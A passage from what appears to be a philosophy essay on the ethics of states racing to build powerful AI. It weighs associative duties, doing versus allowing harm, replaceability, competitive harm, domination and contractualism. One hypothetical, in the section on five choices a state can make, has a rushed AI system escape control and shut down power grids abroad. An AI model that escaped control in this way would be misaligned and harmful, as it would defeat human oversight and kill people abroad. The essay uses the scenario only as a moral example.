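Lazar's argument also does not justify war against an enemy that threatens only a country's institutions or territory, because he doubts that parents owe it to their children to defend these. It would therefore not support a race for economic growth or for influence over global standards. It might support a race to prevent foreign domination, but only if people's lives or other vital interests were at stake.

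His meteor case also involves a choice between one life and one other. In the earlier illustration, where racing adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, racing by the United States would kill about 8 million foreigners on average. To save as many Americans, it would have to reduce each American's chance of being killed by more than 2 percentage points. A war or a conquest could be that deadly, but the government would need evidence that racing made such a disaster much less likely.

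McMahan, in *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"* (2014), objects that the woman in Lazar's example only redirects a danger that already exists. He compares this with a case from Philippa Foot, in which doctors can save five patients only by releasing a gas that will kill another patient. Releasing the gas seems wrong even though the death would be a side effect. McMahan thinks the woman would also be wrong to stop the meteor with a bomb if the explosion killed a bystander. The added risk from a race is a new danger, so if McMahan is right, Lazar's argument does not justify imposing it.

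McMahan also points out that a soldier almost never knows that killing a particular enemy will save his child. At most he may know that it slightly reduces the child's risk. Weaker ties also justify less harm, so nobody may kill a bystander as a side effect of saving a neighbor. Both points seem to apply even more to an AI race than to war. A country under attack can see who is trying to kill its people, but a government in a race mostly acts on forecasts.

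Lazar answers in *A Reply to McMahan* that some killings of innocent people are less wrong than others, and that associative duties can justify the less wrongful ones. He counts killing soldiers among these, partly because soldiers are less vulnerable than civilians. He does not answer the point about creating new dangers. His comparison doesn't help a racing state much either, because people in a bystander nation have not chosen to fight and can hardly defend themselves. The racing state can at least say that it does not intend their deaths.

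### Where nationality counts

Davis handles war differently. He begins with Hurka's example of a father who can save his daughter from an attacker only by throwing a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Hurka thinks the father may throw it, even if it kills more than one bystander, and that a nation at war may likewise show some preference for its own civilians. Critics reply that nobody may throw the grenade to save a mere compatriot, so nationality can't justify such a preference in war either.

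Davis answers that some ties give people reasons for partiality only in certain settings. A violinist in a quintet may have a special reason to help the cellist buy a new bow, but none to help with her other bills. Compatriots who survive a plane crash on a desert island likewise have no special reason to favor one another when sharing food. But if a ship from their country's navy arrived with room for only some of the survivors, Davis thinks the crew would have reason to take its own nationals first, because the navy is an institution that compatriots share. He thinks a fishing crew from the same country would have no such reason. War involves several shared institutions, and attackers often choose their victims by nationality, so he concludes that partiality toward compatriots has a place in war even if it has none on the island.

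This distinction raises a difficulty for AI races because private companies build most AI systems. A company that races for profit resembles the fishing boat, and its engineers' nationality gives it no special reason to put their compatriots first. A public program to defend the country would be more like the navy.

Even if a government showed that its public AI program is a shared national project, it would still have to show that the project justifies the danger to foreigners. Davis claims only that nationality is relevant in war, and he leaves open whether it is a strong enough reason to justify serious harm. The case is even weaker in peacetime, because a bystander nation has not attacked anyone for being American or Chinese.

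### Vaccines, a dam and an AI program

Suppose a country buys ten million vaccine doses during a pandemic. On Miller's view, the government may vaccinate its own elderly people before equally vulnerable foreigners. It can point out that its citizens paid for the doses and share a health service. Many people would object if the government then vaccinated healthy 20-year-olds while nurses abroad were unprotected, but they would probably disagree about how many doses it should give away.

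The objection changes if the government seizes doses a neighboring country has already paid for, or tests a risky version of the vaccine on foreigners without their knowledge. The government would then be taking something from foreigners or endangering them, and its citizens' duty to help each other would not justify that. Most people would accept this asymmetry between favoring compatriots in aid and harming foreigners for them in the vaccine case.

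A dam on a shared river is harder to judge. Suppose it supplies electricity to cities upstream and leaves less water for farms across the border. The upstream government may say it has only stopped giving the farmers a benefit. The farmers will say it has taken their water, and who is right depends on who was entitled to the water. But the dam could also burst and drown the farmers. They have a right not to be drowned, whoever is entitled to the water, so partiality does not justify this risk, just as it did not justify the chemical plant.

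Suppose there is no dam, and a natural flood is about to kill one person upstream. An engineer can open a gate to send the water across the border, where it will kill one farmer instead. Miller's view of the trolley implies that she should leave the gate closed. Lazar's argument implies that she may open it if the person upstream is her child, and perhaps also if the person is someone else's child and the parents have authorized her to act for them. Someone could agree with Lazar about the gate and still oppose the dam, because a burst dam would create a flood where there was none.

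An AI program can raise all these issues together. Suppose a state uses a powerful model to discover drugs and defend hospitals, but only for its own citizens. Miller's view allows the state to favor them to some extent, both in sharing the drugs and in protecting people from attackers. But if the state also cut corners on safety to get the model early, the added risk to foreigners is more like the danger that the dam will burst, and the benefits to citizens give foreigners no reason to accept that risk.

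One state might keep all the benefits of its AI at home but stop whenever it finds a serious safety problem, while another shares the drugs its AI develops with the whole world but races. If the asymmetry between withholding aid and doing harm is sound, the selfish state may owe foreigners more help, but the generous state wrongs them more seriously by risking their lives. A utilitarian would compare the lives saved by the drugs with the expected deaths from the race, and might prefer the generous state.

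## Whether a racing state does harm or allows it

A government can try to win an AI race without building anything itself, by paying companies, repealing rules that slow them down, declining to write new ones or rejecting a treaty. If a rushed system then kills people abroad, the government may say that it only failed to prevent the deaths, and so should be judged by the more lenient standard that applies to withholding aid. Whether it is right depends on what separates doing harm from allowing it, and philosophers disagree about that.

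### Three accounts of the distinction

Most people in rich countries allow people abroad to die of starvation. Foot (1967) writes in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* that there is something wrong with them for doing so, but that it would be nonsense to equate this with sending poisoned food.

Foot explains the difference between doing and allowing harm by the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Suppose a cart rolls down a hill and injures a man at the bottom. If a woman pushed the cart, she started the sequence and so did harm. In later work Foot adds that someone who keeps a sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped also does harm. If the cart was already rolling and the woman could have put a rock in its path but didn't, she only allowed the harm. If a rock was already in the way and she removed it, she enabled the harm, which Foot counts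 as a kind of allowing even though the woman acted. Inaction can also be a way of doing something, as when an actor spoils a play by staying at home.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, ties the distinction more closely to action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he thinks a person does harm if his most direct contribution to it is an action, whether his own or that of some object, and allows harm if that contribution is a failure to act. Removing the rock is therefore a way of doing harm. In Quinn's test case, a train passenger on his way to rescue some drowning people sees someone tied to the track ahead. He could stop the train but doesn't, because he wants it to take him to the rescue. Quinn thinks the passenger kills the person on the track, since the train's movement serves his purpose. If he had left the train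 running for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, he would only have allowed the death.

Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, keeps Foot's idea of a sequence but asks who had a claim to the barrier. A boulder is rolling toward Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car will stop it. Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. Woollard thinks Bob did harm if the car was Victor's, because people can normally expect others to leave their property alone, and removing the car is part of what killed him. If the car was Bob's, she thinks he only allowed the harm. She also thinks that if a snake had bitten Bob, it would have been permissible for him to drive his own car to the hospital, but not Victor's.

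Quinn defends the moral importance of the distinction by appealing to a person's say over his own body. If others may kill him whenever they would gain more than he would lose, he has no real say, and his body seems to belong to the community. This reasoning protects a farmer in Peru from Americans as much as from other Peruvians. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett disagrees. In his view, a person does harm if most of the ways he could have behaved would have avoided it, and allows harm if most would not. The number of alternatives hardly seems to matter morally, so Bennett concludes that killing seems worse than letting die mainly because it is usually easier to avoid. If he is right, a racing state does little to excuse itself by showing that it only allowed a disaster, and people should ask instead how easily it could have prevented the disaster.

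### Enabling harm

Foot and Quinn disagree about the woman who removes the rock. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, whose book on global poverty Woollard is discussing, think that she enables harm, which they distinguish from both doing and merely allowing it. They say people do harm when they act and an unbroken causal process runs from the act to the victim, as when the woman pushes the cart. People allow harm when both are absent. The woman who removes the rock has acted, but the process that injures the man runs through the cart and not through her. Barry and Øverland cite surveys in which people were more willing to say that she did harm if she knew the man would be badly hurt and could easily have left the rock alone.

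Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, explains why enabling harm is worse than allowing it. The victim can tell the person who enabled the harm that he would have been fine if she had not been there, which he couldn't say to a bystander who failed to help. Barry and Øverland therefore think that people should give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. They consider it especially bad to enable harm by knowingly supplying the means, as a country does when it sells arms to a dictator who terrorizes his people.

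### Five choices a state can make

Suppose a company or government laboratory develops an AI system too quickly, and the system escapes control and shuts down power grids abroad, killing thousands. No attacker is involved, so the deaths do not come about through someone else's crime. The four accounts give the following results for this case.

| The state's choice | Foot | Quinn | Woollard | Barry and Øverland |
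|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the system in a government program | Doing | Doing | Doing | Doing |
| Subsidizing the company that builds it | Allowing, unless the project would otherwise have stopped | Doing | Probably doing | Enabling |
| Repealing a safety rule | Allowing | Doing | Depends on who has a claim to the rule | Enabling |
| Declining to regulate | Allowing | Allowing, unless the company is carrying out the state's purpose | Allowing | Allowing |
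| Refusing a treaty | Allowing | Usually allowing | Allowing | Allowing |

The government program is the clearest case of doing harm because its engineers act for the state. Subsidies are harder to classify. Foot's examples of enabling include giving someone money and so allowing him to get back on his feet. But if the company would have abandoned the project without public money, the state kept a dangerous sequence going, which is a way of doing harm. Woollard thinks a bank transfer can be a link in a sequence just as a push can. For Barry and Øverland, a state that knowingly pays for a dangerous project looks like the country that sells arms.

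A state seems to have its strongest claim to have only allowed harm when it declines to regulate AI companies. Quinn's train example makes that claim less certain. A government might leave the companies alone because it thinks regulation would not work, and it might be glad if somebody else made them safer. A racing government leaves them alone because it wants the system they are building and wants it soon, much as the passenger on the train wants to arrive. Companies, unlike trains, make their own decisions, but the comparison fits better the more a state relies on them to win its race.

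A state that refuses a treaty is like someone who fails to put a rock in the cart's path. If it also stops other countries from concluding a treaty among themselves, it prevents a barrier from coming into existence, which Barry and Øverland treat like removing one. Breaking a treaty already in force is worse on Woollard's view, because the other members have a claim to the protection it gives them. If members can leave after a year's notice, that claim probably lasts only until the year is up.

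### Repealing a safety rule

Suppose a law forbids companies from running very capable AI systems until independent engineers have checked that someone can shut them down. A rival state is catching up, so the government repeals the law. A company then skips the check, loses control of its system, and people die abroad.

On Quinn's view the government did harm, because it contributed by acting. Awkwardly, this implies that a neighboring state that never had such a law has only allowed harm, even though its companies are just as dangerous. The first state, too, would only have allowed harm if it had never protected anyone.

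McMahan's account avoids this result. He imagines a man who learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give 10% of his income to save people in a poor village. The man phones to stop the payment. Although he has acted, he seems to have let the villagers die rather than killed them. McMahan contrasts him with someone who kills an enemy leaping from a burning building by pulling away a firefighter's net. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, McMahan thinks withdrawing protection counts as allowing harm only if the person who withdraws it also provided it, and it either needs more from him to keep working or has not yet started to work. The safety law meets these conditions, since the government made it and has to keep paying inspectors to enforce it. The government would not meet them if it ordered a company to remove a shutdown device that already worked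 on its own.

But McMahan's test may be too lenient on the government. The man with the accountant had nothing to do with the villagers' poverty, while the safety law restrained companies that the government licenses and may fund. A better comparison might be an executioner who opens a trapdoor under a man with a noose around his neck. The executioner clearly kills the man, even if he owns the trapdoor and has to keep holding it closed. One explanation is that nothing threatened the man's life until the trapdoor opened. Barry and Øverland similarly think that a woman does harm if she removes a rock from under the wheel of a cart standing at the top of a hill, because she sets the cart moving.

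It therefore matters whether the danger already existed when the government repealed the law. If a company had built its system and was only waiting for the check, the repeal removed an obstacle from the path of something already moving. If the government repealed the law to get companies to start projects they would never have begun under it, the repeal is more like opening the trapdoor. Unlike a cart, a company can choose not to start, so this comparison is weaker if the government merely permits the projects and stronger if it also pushes for them.

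Woollard would ask whether the foreigners had a claim to the law. Needing its protection would not give them one, just as Victor's need did not give him a claim to Bob's car. They would have one if the government had promised other countries to keep the law in return for something, such as access to their chip factories. Woollard also thinks that, even without a promise, allowing harm through an action is harder to justify than allowing it through inaction.

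Governments have made choices like this before. In 1995 the US Congress repealed federal speed limits, and many states then raised theirs. Lee's *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* cites a study that attributes 12,545 deaths over the next decade to the repeal. Few people would say that Congress killed these people. But most of those who bore the risk could also drive faster and vote their representatives out. If Congress had lifted safety rules only for trucks bound for Mexico, the repeal would have been the same kind of act, but the victims would have had a much stronger complaint.

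Repealing a safety rule usually counts as enabling harm. It needs more justification than never having made the rule, but less than building the dangerous system. Repeal comes close to doing harm if the government had promised other countries that it would keep the rule, or if it repealed the rule to get new dangerous projects started.

### Whether governments can merely allow harm

Sorting policies into those that do harm and those that allow it would be pointless if governments could never merely allow harm. Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that the distinction between acts and omissions does not apply to governments. They assume, relying on disputed research, that each execution prevents about 18 murders. On that assumption, more people die if a government fights murder with prison and other measures but not the death penalty. They deny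 that choosing this policy is an omission, because a government always has some policy on murder and can only choose which one. Likewise, a court that refuses to stop a factory from polluting a neighbor's air gives the factory a right to pollute.

They add that the usual reasons for judging omissions less harshly don't apply to officials. One such reason is that a duty to help everyone would take over a private person's life, but an official can't object that enforcing the law restricts her freedom.

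If Sunstein and Vermeule are right, a government that leaves AI companies unregulated may be as responsible for a disaster as one that builds the system. A racing state could also use their argument to say that if it held back and a tyranny won, it would be responsible for whatever the tyranny did. But they base their case on a government's authority over the people it regulates, and Washington can regulate a laboratory in California but not one in Beijing. Their argument is therefore a stronger objection to lax regulation at home than to restraint toward a rival. They might not accept this limit, since they also point out that refusing to go to war can lead to civilian deaths.

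Hosein, in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, replies that they have attacked the wrong distinction. A driver whose car has run onto the sidewalk must turn the wheel to avoid a pedestrian, and if she does nothing, she kills him. Similarly, a government acts under both packages but kills people only under Package B. Hosein grants that government policies affect who dies, but points out that many innocent acts do too. If a man accidentally trips a traveler, and she misses her flight and is murdered in the airport, he has not killed her. Hosein thinks that to share responsibility for a killing, a person or state must usually do something more, such as encouraging the killer or deliberately supplying the means.

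*Killing in Good Conscience*, another reply to Sunstein and Vermeule, objects that their argument would justify any injustice by a state that promised less harm overall. Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, answers that an execution is a purposeful killing and an unjustified punishment, unlike a murder the state failed to deter. Her reply is less useful against racing, because a racing state neither punishes foreigners nor aims at their deaths.

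Lee agrees with Hosein about the mistaken target but doubts that the distinction fully excuses the state. He imagines a prisoner who can free her five children only by shooting another prisoner. Killing is worse than letting die, but she also has a duty to protect her children, so it is not obvious that she would be right to refuse. A racing government could claim a similar duty to its citizens. Hosein would answer that nobody can take on a duty to give away what belongs to others. A bodyguard, for example, can't promise his client a stranger's life.

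Hosein also discusses a case in which someone ties a man's hands as an attacker approaches, and so shares responsibility for the man's injuries. States seem to do something similar when they forbid people to enforce their own rights by force. Hosein thinks this doesn't make the state complicit in crimes it fails to prevent, because everyone is safer when the state does the enforcing. But if a racing state keeps other governments from shutting down a dangerous data center on its territory and also refuses to regulate it, foreigners lose one form of protection without gaining another. The state could reply that all countries benefit from a rule against foreign intrusion, but that rule seems fair only if each state controls the dangers on its own territory.

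### Restraint and a rival's harm

If a state holds back and its rival builds a system that kills people, the state that held back has normally only allowed those deaths. If it had raced and its own system had caused a similar disaster, it would have done harm or at least enabled it. Anyone who thinks doing harm is morally worse than allowing it should therefore find restraint easier to justify.

Foot describes a tyrant who threatens to torture five people unless we torture one. If harms we allow counted as much as harms we do, anyone could make it our duty to commit an atrocity by threatening a worse one. Hosein also does not think that someone may drive over an injured person on the road to reach five drowning people. So if racing would cause 100 expected deaths abroad, and restraint would let a rival cause 150 deaths among other people, preventing the larger number of deaths would not be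 enough to justify racing.

Restraint loses some of this advantage when the same people face both dangers. Suppose racing exposes everyone abroad to a 1% risk of death but spares each of them a 2% risk from the rival. Then nobody is in the position of the person on the road, who would die for the sake of others. A state that relied on this reply would need good evidence for both figures.

A state may also have helped create its rival's program, perhaps by selling the rival chips or failing to guard a model that the rival stole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has poisoned a man's tea and can still warn him before he drinks it. She seems to have a stronger duty to warn him than to save five strangers from drowning. But she may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. By the same reasoning, a state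 that helped its rival has a special duty to limit the danger, but it may not shift that danger onto bystander nations.

### The defense that someone else would build it anyway

A racing state may admit that it does harm but argue that restraint would change nothing, because another state would build the same system. Philosophers call this replaceability. In an example by Frances Howard-Snyder, an SS officer named Franz tortures a prisoner to death. If he had stayed home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz is still a killer, and Howard-Snyder thinks that Hans's presence doesn't make Franz's crime less wrong. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, gives the reason in a similar case of two assassins: the events that actually killed the victim began with the one who fired. So the fact that another state would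 build the system does not turn doing harm into allowing it.

But a harm can sometimes be easier to justify when others would cause it anyway. Barry imagines ten people who separately dump waste into a river and poison Sally, who lives downstream. The waste of any five would have killed her, so all ten are responsible, though none of them made the difference. Now suppose one of them, Susan, knows that the others will dump enough to kill Sally, and that by adding her own waste she can save two other people. Barry thinks Susan may do it, but not if her waste were needed to kill Sally.

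Replaceability therefore helps justify taking part only for someone who has a serious reason to do so. Barry thinks it would be wrong for Susan to dump her waste just to avoid a trip to the town dump. Saving her job might justify it, but she would still owe Sally compensation. A state that races to prevent its people's conquest might have a reason like saving the two, while the reason of a state that races for market share is closer to avoiding the trip. Barry applies the same view to governments. If eight of ten countries vote to keep trade rules that harm the poor, each of the eight is responsible, even though the rules would have stayed in place without its vote.

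For this defense to work, the harm must also be the same whether or not the state takes part in the race. If two AI programs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, one program creates a 10% risk and two create a 19% risk. The second adds 9 percentage points, nearly as much as it would add alone, so the first program is almost no excuse for running the second. The defense is more plausible if only the first state to finish creates a danger, since one state dropping out might then barely change the risk.

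Two racing states may each use this defense, citing the other. Suppose each would build its system whatever the other did, and either system would cause the same disaster. Each can truthfully say that it made no difference, though not that its rival forced it to race. Together they would have killed people who would have lived if both had stopped. Barry notes that Sally doesn't lose her claim to compensation just because more people poisoned her than necessary, and the same is true of the disaster's victims.

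Suppose each state is racing only because the other is. If either visibly stopped, the other would stop too, so neither can defend itself by saying that the disaster would have happened anyway. The defense can work for one of them only if they differ, as when one would stop if its rival did but the rival would never stop. The rival can't use the same defense, because it could have ended the race by stopping.

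Governments seldom know which kind of rival they face, and a state that makes an honest mistake about this is less to blame. But a state that would stop if its rival did has strong reason to offer a treaty under which both stop and each can check that the other has. If it refuses such a treaty when its rival offers one, it can no longer say that its rival would have built the system anyway.

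## Whether losing a technology race is a harm or a missed benefit

The losers of an AI race might complain about the winner's actions even if the race led to no accident, war or terrorist attack. Suppose State A builds a very powerful AI before its rival, State B. The technology spreads, and B's average income rises by 10% over the next few years, compared with the 30% it would have risen if B had won. B has the same soldiers and weapons as before, and A does not attack. But A's AI can find B's submarines and jam its communications, so B could no longer defend itself if A did attack.

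People in B are richer than they were, so A might say it has benefited them. They might answer that A has deprived them of two-thirds of the gain they could have had, and of their security. Who is right depends partly on the baseline, the situation we compare an outcome with to decide whether it harmed someone.

### Three baselines

The historical baseline is how people fared before. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, argues that a person is harmed only if one of their interests becomes worse than it was. On this view, A did not harm B's income, but B's security did get worse. Perry also denies that a person's interests add up to a single total, so B's extra income would not cancel the lost security.

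The counterfactual baseline for judging harm is how people would have fared otherwise. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) calls this view of harm intuitively plausible, but "otherwise" can mean several things. After State A won the race, State B's income was 20 points lower than if B had won, but 10 points higher than if nobody had built the AI and B's income had stayed flat. If State C would have won a week later with the same results for B, A's win made no difference to B.

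Perry thinks a baseline must be wrong if it implies, for this last reason, that A does no harm. If a man's fire burns down a house, he has harmed the owner, even if a second fire would have destroyed it at the same moment. Perry also objects that the counterfactual baseline can't by itself distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. B would be richer if A gave it the AI for free, but A does not harm B by keeping it.

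By the historical baseline, someone who prevents a patient from recovering does not harm her, because she is no worse off than before. Yet she seems to have suffered a harm. Perry suggests, very tentatively, that the harm lies in interfering with the body's natural tendency to heal. The same problem arises with income. If B's income was on course to rise by 15% without anyone's AI, and competition from A cut the rise to 10%, B is richer than before, but A has set back growth that was already under way.

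The third baseline is what people were entitled to. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg imagines a doctor who improves a patient's condition, but by less than she would have without her negligence. He thinks she harmed the patient, because she had a duty to do better. By the same reasoning, A harmed B if A had promised to share the technology and didn't, or if A won with research stolen from B. The table applies the three baselines to B, with three versions of the counterfactual baseline.

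| Compared with | B's income | B's ability to defend itself |
|---|---|---|
| Before A won | 10% higher | Much worse |
| B winning | 20 points lower | Much worse |
| Nobody building the AI | 10% higher | Much worse |
| State C winning instead | The same | The same |
| What B was entitled to | No loss, unless A stole or broke a promise | Disputed |

The last entry is disputed because no state has a right to a particular military rank, but most people think every state has a right to run its own affairs. A has become able to interfere with B's affairs but has not done so.

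### Why losing a fair contest usually wrongs nobody

In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) distinguishes harm as any setback to a person's interests from harm as a violation of the person's rights. He thinks the criminal law should be concerned only with harms that are both. People who lose contests often have their interests set back without having their rights violated. Feinberg's earlier essay, *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* (1978), defines competitive harms as setbacks to people's interest in a position relative to others, such as victory. If two runners both want the gold medal, at least one will usually suffer such a harm, however well everyone behaves.

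In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic explanation of why society gives losing competitors no right to be spared their loss. Whoever does well in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination profits from other people's wasted effort and disappointment, but people in general are better off if everyone can pursue their aims without worrying about this. Mill makes an exception for those who win by fraud, treachery or force.

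Philosophers disagree about what excuses the winner. According to Cornell's *Competition Wrongs* (2020), Arthur Ripstein and Ronald Dworkin think the loser had no right to the prize. Dworkin compares people to swimmers in separate lanes, who wrong one another only by crossing into someone else's lane. Cornell instead thinks the competition's benefit to society gives competitors a limited license to harm one another. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of two boxers who should each think only about winning, but in a match with padded gloves, rules against fouls and a doctor who can stop the fight.

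If Ripstein and Dworkin are right, A needs to show only that it took nothing that belonged to B. If Cornell is right, A must also show that the race was good for the public and that A won in a way that served this purpose. A might be able to show this if the race brought new medicines sooner and A tested its systems properly, but not if A won by skipping the tests.

Cornell adds that a competitor can have a complaint of its own when a rival breaks a rule that exists to protect the public. A juice maker that loses customers to a rival that uses a misleading label has a grievance that other citizens don't share. Similarly, if B lost because it stopped to test its systems and A didn't, A has endangered everyone and also wronged B in particular.

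Racing states also try to slow each other down. In another of Feinberg's examples, someone wrongfully detains a model so that she misses the Miss America pageant, which she would have won. Perry thinks this harms her because it takes away an opportunity she already had. If A sabotages B's data center, it does much the same to B. If A refuses to sell its own chips to B, that is more like refusing to lend the model a dress. It is harder to say whether A harms B by pressing other countries not to sell it chips, since B had no right to those chips but did have willing sellers.

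### Whether an AI race is that kind of contest

People accept losses in sport and business partly because everyone plays by known rules. Drissen and Engelen (2024) note in *Putting yourself on the line* that rules distinguish a competition from a war of all against all. States have some rules, such as the ban on attacking one another, but they have not agreed how safe an AI system must be before someone may run it, and no authority can disqualify a state that cheats. Most countries, such as Peru, also never entered the race, yet its winner might be able to dominate them.

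Ordinary contests also have limited stakes. *Principles of stakes fairness in sport* (Brown, 2015) discusses Lesley Jacobs's view that a contest with fair rules can still be unfair because of its prizes. Jacobs thinks it is rarely fair for the winner to take everything. He also wants to limit the danger to competitors, so that boxers don't have to fight with bare fists for unlimited rounds. And he wants to keep one contest from deciding others, so that a chess champion doesn't also get to run the courts. A state that won a decisive strategic advantage, however, might win every military, economic and diplomatic contest at once.

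Losers can usually try again, too. A carmaker that has a bad year can design a better car. But a country can't count on catching up with a rival that has a decisive strategic advantage, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, so the loser of a race for that advantage may not get another chance.

Hussain (2020), in *Pitting People Against Each Other*, explains why some contests, even fair ones, are morally worse than games. He imagines a physics department with two junior professors, each with a 50% chance of a permanent job under either of two schemes. Under the first, each gets a job if her own work is good enough. Under the second, there is one job and the better physicist gets it. Hussain objects to the second scheme because neither physicist can succeed without ruining the other's hopes. This matters more than it would in a friendly game of tennis because the prize is important and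 the physicists can't easily leave.

Hussain writes about institutions whose members owe each other a kind of care, and rival states may owe each other less. Still, his two schemes fit different parts of an AI race. A and B can both use AI to cure diseases, just as two physicists can both get jobs under the first scheme, but only one of A and B can be supreme. A race for market share is fairly close to ordinary competition, since trade has rules and losing firms can try again, while a race for a decisive strategic advantage meets none of the conditions that normally excuse the winner.

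### Income, exports and military rank

Each of B's losses should be considered separately, because A may be able to justify some but not others. The 20 points of extra income that B would have gained by winning are a missed benefit. A owes B no more for them than the government in the epidemic owed its neighbor for the drugs it kept, and perhaps less, because B is not poor and nobody there will die for lack of the money.

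Falling export income is a setback in the historical sense. Suppose many people in B write software for foreign customers, and A's AI begins to do the same work for a tenth of the price. These programmers are worse off than before, even though B's average income has risen. But they had no right to keep their customers. Cornell quotes the judge and economist Richard Posner, who says that a new gas station transfers wealth from its competitor's owner to the new station's owner without reducing the total. Destroying the competitor's pumps would be different. The programmers may have a strong claim to aid if they can't find other work, but that is different from a right to keep their customers.

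Relative power is a positional good, meaning that its value to one owner depends on how much others have. B's military rank can therefore fall without any change in B. If that alone wronged B, every country that grew faster than its neighbors would be wronging them. But B has also lost protection. Suppose a man invents a key that opens every lock on his street. He hasn't touched anyone's door, but his neighbors' locks no longer keep him out. Similarly, B's weapons no longer protect it from A, so B now depends on A's goodwill.

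### Power that is never used

In philosophy, republicanism is a theory of freedom unrelated to the American party. Its best-known modern defender, Philip Pettit, holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if he never does. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master never beats him or gives him an order he minds, but the slave lives as he likes only because the master lets him. Republicans think holding such power over someone is a wrong in itself. On this view, A wrongs B without threatening it, because B's parliament can pass laws only as long as A permits it.

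A mild example of such dependence came in June 2026, when the US government briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models and barred OpenAI from releasing its model GPT-5.6 to the public. Foreign users got their access back, but a republican would point out that they remained just as dependent on Washington. Winter-Levy and his colleagues advise middle powers to gain control of something the AI industry needs, so that the United States would be reluctant to cut them off. A republican would approve of this advice, because republicans want power to be checked. But a country that can fall back on older or freely available models is much less dependent than the slave.

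Critics of republicanism reply that unused power harms nobody. If A never interferes, its power leaves nobody in B poorer, injured or silenced, and people in B should care only about how likely A is to interfere. Luxembourg could not stop a German invasion by itself, but Germany does not seem to wrong Luxembourg just by having a larger army. A republican can answer that Germany cannot invade at will because treaties, courts and allies restrain it. Those restraints might not hold back a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

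Power can also change what people do even if its holder does nothing. B's government might drop a tax on A's companies, or turn away A's dissidents, because it fears A's reaction. People then lose money or protection, and the critics can count these losses as harms. The two sides disagree only about cases where A never would interfere and B acts as if A's AI did not exist.

Even there, both sides may be partly right, because domination may wrong people without harming them. Someone who lets himself into your house while you are away, naps in your bed and leaves no trace has violated your rights without setting back your interests. In Feinberg's terms, he has wronged you but not harmed you. Ripstein, who has written about harmless trespass, says that losing a fair contest never amounts to despotism by the winner, however badly the loser suffers. That is true of a contest to sell mousetraps,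 but when the prize is power over the losers, winning can amount to despotism even if the contest was fair.

If the wrong is A's unchecked power, A could reduce that power without giving up its AI, for instance by letting other countries share control over the AI's military uses. B would then have to trust A not to cancel the arrangement, since A might be strong enough to do so.

### What fear of losing can justify

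A state deciding whether to race must classify its own possible losses in the same way. People may usually impose more risk on others to prevent a serious harm than to gain a benefit. An ambulance driver may run a red light with a dying patient on board, but nobody may run one to reach an auction on time. If B stands to lose only the extra 20 points of income, it is like the driver on the way to the auction, because racing would endanger foreigners to make compatriots richer.

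B has a somewhat better reason if it fears losing exports, since its programmers would then be worse off than they are now. This still would not justify imposing much risk on outsiders. A bakery losing customers to a new competitor may cut its prices, but it may not save money by running a faulty gas oven under other people's apartments. The fear of living at another state's mercy is far more serious, and it could support a claim of self-defense.

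But if losing in this way is a harm or a wrong, then winning inflicts it on others. A can't call its own defeat subjugation and B's defeat a missed opportunity unless the two states would behave differently after winning. Many people who want their state to race say that their own government would use its power gently and the rival would not. They are assuming that unused power harms nobody, so they should count the rival's victory as a harm only to the extent that the rival would probably abuse its power.

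Some invented figures show how much this matters to a bystander nation such as Peru. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage if the state holds back. If the state races, the rival's chance falls to 20%, but the state has a 40% chance of gaining the advantage itself. There is a 30% chance that the rival would abuse such power, and a 5% chance that the state would.

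If only abuse matters, racing makes Peru safer, because the chance that someone abuses power over it falls from 15% to 8%. If domination is itself a wrong, as the republican view holds, racing makes Peru's position worse, because the chance that someone dominates it rises from 50% to 60%. The racing state's own citizens are better off on either view, since their chance of falling under the rival's power drops from 50% to 20%. A Peruvian who accepts the republican view therefore has a complaint against the race even apart from the risk of catastrophe.

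## Contractualist objections to small risks imposed on billions of people

The worst thing an AI race could do to most people abroad is kill them. In the earlier illustration, racing adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. That amounts to 8.3 million expected deaths, but only a small risk to any one person, such as a farmer in Peru. Utilitarians consider the total expected deaths, while contractualists consider the objections each person could raise to the race. Contractualists disagree among themselves about what objections the farmer could raise.

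### Scanlon's test

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version of contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his test, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. A person can't reasonably reject a principle just because it burdens her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, she must compare her burden with those the alternatives would place on others, and withdraw her objection if every alternative would burden someone else more. The test concerns what people could reasonably reject, so a state might pass it without getting anyone's consent.

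Scanlon does not let people add their complaints together. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) retells Scanlon's example of Jones, who is suffering very painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room. The only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. No viewer would lose more than 15 minutes of football, so none has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, and the station must stop the broadcast however many people are watching.

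This rule would protect a foreigner whom the race was certain to kill. If racing made every American slightly richer and killed one particular farmer in Peru, the farmer could reject it, and the Americans could not override his objection by adding up their gains. But nobody knows whom a race will kill, or whether it will kill anyone. Most unintended harm is similarly uncertain because it comes from lawful activities that only carry some risk, as Fried (2015) points out in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation*. Contractualists therefore have to decide how strong a complaint against a risk is.

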